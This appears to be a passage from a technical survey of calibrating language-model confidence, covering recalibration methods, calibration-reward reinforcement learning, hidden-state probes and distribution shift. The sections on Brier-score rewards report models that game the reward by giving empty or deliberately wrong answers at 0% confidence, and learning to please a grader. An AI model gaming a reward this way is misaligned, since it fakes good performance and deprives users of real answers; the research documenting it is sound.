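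The twofold gap in resolution between sampling agreement and stated confidence is less likely to carry over to larger models, because small models are especially bad at stating confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In Cacioli's tests, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81, which leaves less room for another signal to do better.

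Outside researchers can get only text from most commercial models. They can still compare a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers, but this costs roughly ten times as much as a single answer. It may be too expensive for routine use if the model reasons at length before each answer.

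## Correcting confidence by recalibration and by training

A developer can correct poor confidence by adjusting the numbers after the model states them, or by training the model to state better ones. Adjusting the numbers can lower the reliability term (REL) but can't raise resolution (RES), while training can do both. Because the model produces the answers whose correctness it forecasts, training can also change the uncertainty term (UNC), sometimes undesirably.

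### Changing the scale

All the usual recalibration methods need graded answers that the developer has set aside for the purpose. Two of them work with log-odds:

z = ln(p/(1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41 and 95% has 2.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature:

1. Convert each stated probability into log-odds.
2. Choose a value of T, divide by it, and convert the result back with p′ = σ(z/T), where σ is the function that probes use.
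3. Calculate the logarithmic score of the new probabilities on the graded answers.
4. Repeat with other values of T, and keep the one with the best score for use on new answers.

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. Model B is right 90% of the time when it states 95%, and 40% of the time when it states 60%. The best temperature for it is 1.45, which turns 95% into 88% and 60% into 57%, and REL falls only from 0.0175 to 0.0117. Dividing log-odds by a temperature can't move a probability across 50%, so it can't turn 60% into 40%.

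For lettered options, the developer divides the model's raw score for each option by T before converting the scores to probabilities. The option with the highest score keeps the highest probability, so the answer doesn't change. The same divisor also controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, but here it affects only the reported probability.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits two constants:

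p′ = σ(az + b)

The constant a stretches or compresses the log-odds, and b shifts them all up or down. Model B needs mostly a shift. With a = 1.03 and b = −0.82, its 95% becomes 90% and its 60% becomes 40%, so REL falls to zero. Two constants can match two frequencies exactly, but if a model stated ten different values, some error would usually remain.

Isotonic regression assumes only that corrected confidence never falls as stated confidence rises. It uses the pooling algorithm of the CORP diagrams to find the rising step function with the smallest squared error on the graded answers, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes. Each new answer is assigned the fraction of graded answers that were correct on the step containing its stated confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents the method as binning in which the data determine the bin edges.

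A more flexible correction can more easily fit chance patterns in the data used to set it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several methods on image classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A version of logistic scaling with about 10,000 constants raised it to 25.5%. Language models may need a different correction, but fitting thousands of constants to a small set of graded answers carries the same risk.

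### What a new scale leaves unchanged

A correction that keeps different confidence values different leaves RES and UNC the same, so any improvement in the Brier score has to come from REL. If the correction is strictly increasing, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and logistic scaling is strictly increasing if a is positive. Evaluators who use fixed bins may still see RES change slightly, because recalibration can move answers into different bins.

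Isotonic regression can merge confidence values, which slightly lowered RES in the earlier example of 100 answers. This loss is harmless if the merged groups differed only by chance, but if the differences were real, the correction discards information the user could have used.

Recalibration can produce excellent reliability even when a model's stated confidence barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) applied logistic scaling to a Llama model whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510. Every corrected value lay between 56% and 61%, and ECE was only 0.021. The corrected model was close to Model A, which states its overall accuracy for every answer. AUROC fell to 0.481 after the correction, which a strictly increasing map could not have caused. A negative value of *a*, rounding, or a different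 set of test answers might explain the drop.

ECE is therefore a poor way to choose between signals once a developer has graded answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found this with models that answer questions about another model's activations. After recalibration on half of the data, nearly every confidence method had a low ECE, including some whose raw confidence had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The methods still differed in AUROC.

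### When the model controls the event

A developer has to change the model to get better resolution from its stated confidence. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times, a program gives each reply a numerical reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing and does not reward the model for stating low confidence.

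The Brier score is proper, but using it as the replacement reward would favor deliberately wrong answers. The reward would be −(c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance. A model that writes a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% gets a reward of 0, the highest possible.

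Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can control the outcome it predicts. If it deliberately answers every question wrong and states zero confidence each time, it gets a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy. In Murphy's decomposition, UNC is zero because every answer is wrong, and REL and RES are zero as well.

Models trained only for accurate confidence can learn to give useless answers with confidence at or near zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that answered 63% of a set of questions correctly and kept training it with the Brier score as the only reward. It ended with an accuracy of 0% and a Brier score of 0.00, because it wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, saw the same behaviour when they trained a model first for correct answers and then only for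 accurate confidence. Given a simple trigonometry problem, the model stated a confidence of 0.5% and replied that the instruction was unclear.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts the squared error:

reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². On average, y equals p, and the squared error equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the first section. The expected reward is therefore

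p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, stating c = p is best because it makes the squared term zero. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The honest 60% answer now has an expected reward of 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still gets 0.

The incentive to try is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

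The weight of the squared error matters too. If the reward is y − k(c − y)², its expected value with honest confidence is

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp)

With k = 2, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward on any question the model would probably get wrong. The expected reward rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1, so RLCR uses the largest safe weight. No weight is safe for the logarithmic score, because its penalty has no limit.

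Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this prediction on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each reward:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
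|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by about 15% on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected if the model gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. An average over all questions could hide this pattern. The same reward wiped out accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and did almost no harm on another, so an unsafe reward doesn't always lead to the exploit. Damani and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, although a model they trained with it on a simple guessing game stopped giving valid answers.

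Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the choice between answering and passing. In the quiz scoring described earlier, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes t the threshold for answering. Across many quizzes with different values of t, a model that states confidence c in effect answers every quiz with a threshold below c and passes on the rest. Averaging the payoffs with a weight of 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward safe from the exploit is an average of this kind, apart from added constants that can't favor wrong answers.

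### Did RLCR improve resolution?

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, once with the correctness reward and once with RLCR. They then tested both versions on HotpotQA and on six other sets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
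| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR did improve resolution, since rescaling confidence could not have raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. But most of the improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA came from the change of scale. The model trained with the correctness reward was almost always close to 100% confident. Replacing its confidence with a constant 63% would have lowered its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.233 without any training, and RLCR's score of 0.21 is about 0.02 better.

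In another experiment, Damani and colleagues applied the squared-error reward only to the part of the reply in which the model discussed and stated its confidence, so that the reward could not affect the answer. Accuracy held up at 62.0% and ECE was a respectable 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The training improved the scale of the stated confidence but did little to make it higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

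The gain in resolution also depended on the model and the task. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.58 with RLCR and 0.53 with the correctness reward. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on mathematics, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model only to judge the first one's answers, and it reached 0.78 with the same ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR had the higher AUROC, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 for the judge.

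On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, RLCR made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but moved it further from the model's actual accuracy. The RLCR model and the model trained with the correctness reward were both right about 91% of the time. The correctness-reward model had an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE was 0.09 only because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy. The RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.30. A developer with some graded answers would prefer the RLCR model, because recalibration can bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy.

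### Scoring the confidence token

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, their program reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible confidence token, from 0 to 100, and calculates

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90 or 60. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.585, and training shifts probability toward lower numbers. If answers of this kind are right with probability p, the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to p. The wrong-answer exploit doesn't arise, because the answer and its grade are fixed before the program calculates the loss.

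The method is cheap. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors and used 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The results below are averages over HotpotQA and four other sets:

| | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

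ConfTuner raised AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and question set, so it generally improved resolution as well as scale. Resolution barely changed for Ministral on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. AUROC rose only from 0.513 to 0.515, although ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.18.

Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after training on the same kind of questions. A proper score determines which confidence is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to state it.

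### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts on a problem, it can only estimate how often it would solve it, but once it has an answer, it can estimate the probability that this answer is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state both probabilities. It scores the confidence stated before reasoning against the share of the model's sampled attempts at the problem that succeed, and the confidence stated after reasoning against the grade of the particular answer, 1 or 0. The total reward is a reward for correctness plus one for following the format, minus the two squared errors.

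Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested them on similar problems (BigMathDigits) and on three sets outside mathematics: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table uses the confidence after reasoning. The skill scores follow from the published Brier scores and accuracies, with each model's own accuracy as the reference:

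| | ECE, before training | ECE, after | AUROC, before training | AUROC, after | Skill score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.24 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | −0.04 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.26 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | −2.4 |
| 30B, BigMathDigits | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 | 0.23 |
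| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.16 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.31 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 | −3.6 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose in every row. But AUROC rose by only 0.001 for the smaller model on GPQA, so in effect only the scale of its confidence improved. On SimpleQA, both models got about 5% of the questions right. Despite the rise in AUROC, they remained so overconfident that always stating 5% confidence would have scored far better.

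It is less clear that stating confidence twice caused the improvement. Finlay and colleagues also trained both models with RLCR. On the three sets outside mathematics, CALIBER gave the smaller model a lower ECE than RLCR did, but the AUROCs differed by less than 0.02 on each set. On GPQA, the larger model had a higher AUROC with CALIBER (0.731) than with RLCR (0.618), but a simpler method, which asks for one confidence after the answer and scores it against the share of successful attempts, reached 0.733. CALIBER's main advantage over the other methods therefore seems to be that the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely.

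The confidence stated after reasoning contains some new information. Outside mathematics, the smaller model raised its first estimate by 5.0 points on average when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. Asking for confidence only before reasoning can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Finlay and colleagues adapted the method of *Confidence Before Answering* to the larger model, its confidence on BigMathDigits had an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of only 0.508, where 0.5 is chance.

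Training can also improve the calibration of a model's confidence while making it worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The training method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models* lowered the ECE of a Phi model from 0.251 to 0.110, but AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.521. The Brier score still improved, from 0.275 to 0.251, so a developer who looked only at the Brier score or ECE would have missed the drop in AUROC.

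### Training on the measure used for checking

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. If a developer trains a model on that score and then reports it as evidence, critics can object that the model has only learned to do well on the test. It might, for example, have learned to state 75% for problems in a certain format. If the grader tends to accept wrong answers that sound certain, training also rewards the model for predicting whether the grader will accept an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

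Choosing which version of a model to report adds a milder form of the problem. Finlay and colleagues saved each model at five points during training and chose one by its ECE and AUROC on the same BigMathDigits questions they used for the reported results. If the five versions are equally good, the one that scores best will look better than it is by up to about 1.2 standard errors on average. The results on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA are better evidence because those sets were not used to choose the version.

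The Brier score still works as a check on new questions, even if the developer trained the model on it. A model can't know the grades of questions it hasn't seen, so on a large new set it can score better than a constant confidence would only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But after this training, a good score is no longer a reason to think the model is honest, because the training rewards a useful number however the model produces it. Training a model on a probe's output makes the probe harder to restore as a check, because the model may learn to change the activations that the probe reads.

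Even on fresh questions, a model that has learned to answer everything wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score, so the developer must also report accuracy and compare it with accuracy before training. A grader not used in training should grade the answers. Once the developer uses the results to choose a model or adjust the reward, the questions are no longer fresh, and the next test needs new ones.

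## What happens when the questions change

Recalibration and training both fit a model's confidence to particular questions. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which researchers checked that confidence and the cases on which people use it. A shift can make an unchanged model's confidence unreliable. Whether a new correction can restore reliability depends on how the cases differ.

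### Three kinds of change

Suppose a user has a record of Model B's answers and therefore reads its "95%" as 90% and its "60%" as 40%. On the 1,000 questions in the record, these readings were exactly right. The user then asks 1,000 new questions, and one of three things has changed:

- The mix is different. The model marks only 200 answers 95% and the other 800 answers 60%, but answers at each level are right as often as before.
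- The base rate is different. The model is right only 10% of the time, but it still marks 77% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones 95%, as it did in the record.
- The relation between confidence and correctness is different. The model is right 70% of the time and uses each level as often as before, but its answers are now 70% right at both levels.

This table scores the user's readings, 90% and 40%, in each case:

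| | Accuracy | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 70% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| Different mix | 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.66 |
| Different base rate | 10% | 0.194 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 0.79 |
| Different relation | 70% | 0.060 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.50 |

The Brier score and AUROC both get worse with the different mix of questions, but the stated confidence doesn't mislead the user, because answers given at 90% and 40% are still correct 90% and 40% of the time. The harder questions get the lower figure more often.

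A change in the mix of questions misleads the user if answers given with the same confidence differ in accuracy from one topic to another. In an earlier example, a stated 80% looked reliable only because medical answers (65% right) and legal answers (95% right) were equally common. If nine in ten questions are medical instead, accuracy falls to 68% and REL rises from zero to 0.0144. Grouping loss therefore also measures how sensitive a model's reliability is to changes in the mix.

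The last two rows have the same Brier score, 0.270, but a user who learns the new frequencies can lower it to 0.076 in the base-rate case and only to 0.210 in the other. In that second case the confidence no longer carries any information, so the user can do no better than stating 70% every time.

### From 90% to 30%

The base-rate case is the easiest to overlook, because the model seems to behave as before. In the original record, 90% of the answers marked 95% were right (540 of 600).

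At 10% accuracy, 100 answers are right and 900 are wrong. The model gives 95% confidence to 77 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones, so only 30% of the answers at that level are right. At the lower confidence level, the share of answers that are right falls from 40% to 3%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, stays at 0.79.

The calculation is simpler with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

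odds at a confidence level = overall odds × (share of right answers at that level / share of wrong answers at that level)

For the higher level, the ratio in brackets is 0.771/0.2, or 3.86. The overall odds fall from 7/3 to 1/9, so the odds at that level fall from 9 to 0.43, a probability of 30%. Every level's odds are multiplied by the same factor, so the log-odds all shift by the same amount, here −3.04. This is logistic scaling with only the shift b to estimate, and the new accuracy determines b.

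A user who grades 50 of the new answers and finds five right would estimate accuracy at 10%, with a standard error of about 4 points. An answer with a stated confidence of 95% would have a 20% chance of being right if accuracy were 6%, and a 39% chance if it were 14%. This range is imprecise but far better than an estimate of 90%.

Statisticians call this kind of change label shift, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they have developed corrections for it. Some of these work without grading the new answers. If accuracy is a, the share of answers marked 95% should be 0.771a + 0.2(1 − a). If that share drops from 60% to 25.7%, a user can solve for a and get 10%.

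This works only if the base rate is what changed. In the example with a different mix, the model gave 20% of its answers a confidence of 95%, and the same equation would give an accuracy of zero, when the true accuracy was 50%. The user can't tell from the confidence values alone which kind of change has occurred, so they still need some graded answers.

### One probe on four question sets

Real shifts usually combine these changes, and one shift can affect two confidence signals differently. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared the stated confidence of two reasoning models with a linear probe. They trained the probe on answers to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. It reads the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning and just before it writes its answer. They then tested both signals on new TriviaQA questions and on three other factual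 sets, with 1,000 questions in each set and ten answers to each question. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

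Accuracy fell by 46 points between TriviaQA and EntityQuestions. The AUROC of stated confidence hardly changed but its ECE tripled, much as it would if only the base rate had changed. The probe's results looked as if the mix of easy and hard questions had changed. It gave more answers low probabilities, and those probabilities stayed accurate. Whether a signal stays calibrated depends on whether it registers the difficulty of the new questions.

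Some of the model's replies had no readable confidence figure, including 28% of those on NQ-open. When Xi and colleagues kept only the questions for which every method had enough scores, the errors in stated confidence barely changed.

SimpleQA is a harder test, and ECE makes the probe look better on it than it was:

| SimpleQA | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
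| Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The terms for stated confidence don't add up exactly to its Brier score, because its values vary within the ten bins. The probe was much more reliable than stated confidence, but it had little resolution, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.061 of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. Its ECE of 0.075 is also larger than that accuracy, 0.066. For the second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's Brier score on SimpleQA was about twice that of the constant forecast. On the other three sets, both probes clearly beat the constant forecast.

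The constant is a demanding reference here because a user wouldn't know the new accuracy in advance. But a small sample of graded answers would be enough to estimate that accuracy, and for these questions the estimate would be more useful than the probe.

Xi and colleagues also applied the TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen was right on 94.4% of the answers they could score. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.64 for stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, because Qwen was nearly always confident and nearly always right.

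Xi and colleagues attribute the probe's error to the difference in accuracy between the two sets, but that difference can't fully explain it. If the probe had scored right and wrong answers as it did on TriviaQA, its average score on MATH-500 would have been about 86%. An ECE of 0.398 means that the average was below 66%. The probe must have given right answers in mathematics lower scores than right answers to trivia questions, so the relation between its score and correctness had changed as well. Because the probe still tended to score right answers above wrong ones, a developer with some graded mathematics answers could recalibrate its scores.

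### Known questions and right answers

Despite the probe's high AUROC on TriviaQA, using its scores to choose among answers was hardly more accurate than taking the most common answer. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen answers were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer, though at least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions.

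To see why, they took the questions where the model's ten answers included both right and wrong ones, and calculated how often the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, this within-question AUROC was 0.74, compared with an overall AUROC of 0.95. It was only 0.59 on NQ-open and 0.56 on SimpleQA. Across all four sets it was 0.65, about the same as when answers were ranked by how often the model gave them (0.64).

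So the probe mainly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly. This is the island effect again, with each question as an island that has its own base rate. The probe can help someone decide which questions to send to a person, but it is little help in choosing among the model's own answers.

Stated confidence and the probe's score are even less reliable when the model makes the same mistake consistently. Xi and colleagues varied the order of the options in MMLU exam questions. When Qwen chose the same wrong option in every order, its stated confidence averaged 89% and the probe's score averaged 67%, although only 4% of those answers were right.

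### Training a model to state the probe's score

A user who sees only text can't run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore trained models to state the probe's scores themselves, a method they call Probe-SD:

1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times and states a confidence each time.
2. The probe scores every answer, and a program replaces the stated confidence with that score, both in the reasoning and after the answer.
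3. Another language model checks whether the wording still fits the new number. The first answer to pass becomes the training example for its question.
4. The developers fine-tune the base version of the model, the one from before instruction training, on 10,000 of these examples.

For instance, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the program changed the stated confidence to 66%. It left the wrong answer in place because the training is meant to change only the model's confidence.

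A variant called Probe-SD-Q gives all answers to a question the average of their probe scores, since the probe is better at judging questions than individual answers. The table compares both with other methods on Qwen. "Elsewhere" is the average over the three sets other than TriviaQA:

| | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, elsewhere | AUROC, elsewhere | Brier score, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
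| Isotonic regression, fitted on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Training on the share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Isotonic regression gave nearly perfect calibration on TriviaQA and poor calibration on the new question sets, though still better than no correction. Probe-SD-Q had the lowest ECE on both, but ConfTuner had a higher AUROC and a slightly better Brier score on the new sets. However, ConfTuner was less consistent within a reply. When the reasoning also included a confidence figure, the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

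The probe's scores made better training targets than the share of right answers among the 20 samples, which is surprising because that share more accurately estimated how often the model would get a question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report only what its hidden states encode and has to memorize the rest question by question, which doesn't help with new questions. In a test that separated the ranking of the targets from their values, 92% of the gain on the new sets came from questions the model almost never answered correctly. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

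The trained model even did better than the probe on mathematics. On MATH-500, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.053. On SimpleQA, every method in the comparison, including ConfTuner and Probe-SD-Q, still had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

### Moving a correction to new questions

Isotonic regression reduced the error on Xi and colleagues' new sets, but in other tests, a correction fitted to the wrong questions was worse than none. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, a method that recalibrates without graded answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records only whether the two answers agree. A single record is a poor estimate of sampling agreement, but the share of matching pairs across many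 questions with similar token confidence estimates it for that confidence level. Isotonic regression then maps token confidence to this share. A second version trains a probe to predict agreement, then recalibrates the probe's output. After either version is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

Zollo and colleagues fitted the method on one set of questions and tested it on another, in three ways. They moved it between groups of languages within one multilingual mathematics set, between that set and GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), and among three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives the average ECE:

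| | Languages | Mathematics sets | Science and trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token confidence | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token confidence | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Recalibrated probe | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Recalibration helped across languages but made token confidence worse when it was fitted on one mathematics set and applied to the other. The same method had reached an ECE of 0.045 on mathematics when the calibration and test questions came from the same set. The two sets differ greatly in difficulty for some models. A Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of the GSM8K problems and 46% of the multilingual ones.

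The recalibrated probe did better than recalibrated token confidence in all three tests, but on mathematics it was only slightly better than raw token confidence. Direct sampling had the lowest error in all three. It needs no fitted scale, which could become inaccurate when the questions change, but here it required 100 answers per question. It still overstated accuracy on factual questions, because a model's sampled answers can agree and be wrong.

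Temperature scaling has the same weakness. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on general instructions and tested it on multiple-choice exams. ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna, but fell for OLMo and Mistral. With temperatures fitted on exam questions, ECE was between 0.022 and 0.059 for all four models. A single temperature is apparently enough for each dataset, but the right value differs between datasets.

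Some systems use confidence only to decide whether to answer, with a threshold chosen to keep errors below a limit. A threshold chosen on one set of questions can be too strict for another, as well as too lenient. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions in one multiple-choice dataset when the threshold came from another, and 69.5% when it came from the same dataset. A threshold from NQ-open let through no TriviaQA answers, even after the researchers added examples from TriviaQA.

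A developer can recalibrate with few graded examples if the model's confidence still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones on the new questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes work by Li and Yang in which about 50 graded examples from the new distribution restored most of the calibration, because ranking carried over better than scale. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that AUROC fell to about 0.5 on much harder biomedical questions. That is no better than chance, so recalibration can recover only the base rate.

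Calibration sometimes transfers across large changes in the questions, as it did from mathematics to graduate-level science for the larger CALIBER model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate "companion" to judge a model's answers, and found that a companion trained on mathematical reasoning stayed well calibrated on factual questions. It also worked for later versions of the model and for models trained in other ways. It was less consistent for models trained for a long time with RLCR, probably because that training changed their internal representations more.

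In these successes, as with Xi and colleagues' probe, developers trained a new signal instead of rescaling an old one. This suggests that training a new signal may help when the questions change, but it doesn't always work, since the same probe also lost its calibration on mathematics.

A model's calibration can change during a conversation even if the questions stay the same. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence over five turns of conversation. Calibration error rose significantly for two of the three models tested. The researchers had predicted that confidence would rise with each turn, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became significantly less confident, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a significant change. In longer conversations, a correction fitted on single questions may therefore need to go up for one model and down for another.

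### Separate checks and rolling corrections

A forecast correction that suits summer showers may be wrong for winter fronts, so meteorologists sometimes verify and correct forecasts separately for each regime, such as a season, a region or a type of weather. The ecPoint system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this for rainfall. It uses a decision tree to sort forecasts by weather conditions and applies a different correction at the end of each branch.

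For a language model, the regimes could be subjects, languages or lengths of task. Correcting each regime separately protects against changes in their mix. But a user must be able to identify the regime before knowing whether the answer is right, and difficulty often isn't visible. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of short factual questions, but Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA. A single "trivia" regime would have combined them. Splitting the record also leaves fewer graded answers for each regime, and a new kind of task has no record at all.

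Another approach is to refit the correction continually on the most recent cases. This can follow a slow change without anyone having to identify its cause, but a record short enough to adapt quickly may be too small to give precise estimates. Suppose a developer uses the last 500 graded answers and Model B's accuracy suddenly drops from 70% to 10%. After 100 new answers, accuracy over the record is still 58%. A record of 100 answers would by then contain only new ones, but only about 26 of them would be marked 95%, so the estimated frequency at that level would have a standard error of 9 points.

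Weather services can refit their corrections daily because they soon learn whether it rained, but someone has to check a language model's answer before its user learns whether it was right. If people check mostly the answers that look doubtful, the checked answers are a biased sample, and the correction for confident answers is based on very few cases. Grading a random share of the answers at every confidence level avoids this.

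### New versions and reforecasts

Neither method works well for a new version of the model, which starts with no record of its own. Providers release new versions often, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that they also update models without changing the name. A user may then unknowingly apply an old correction to a new model.

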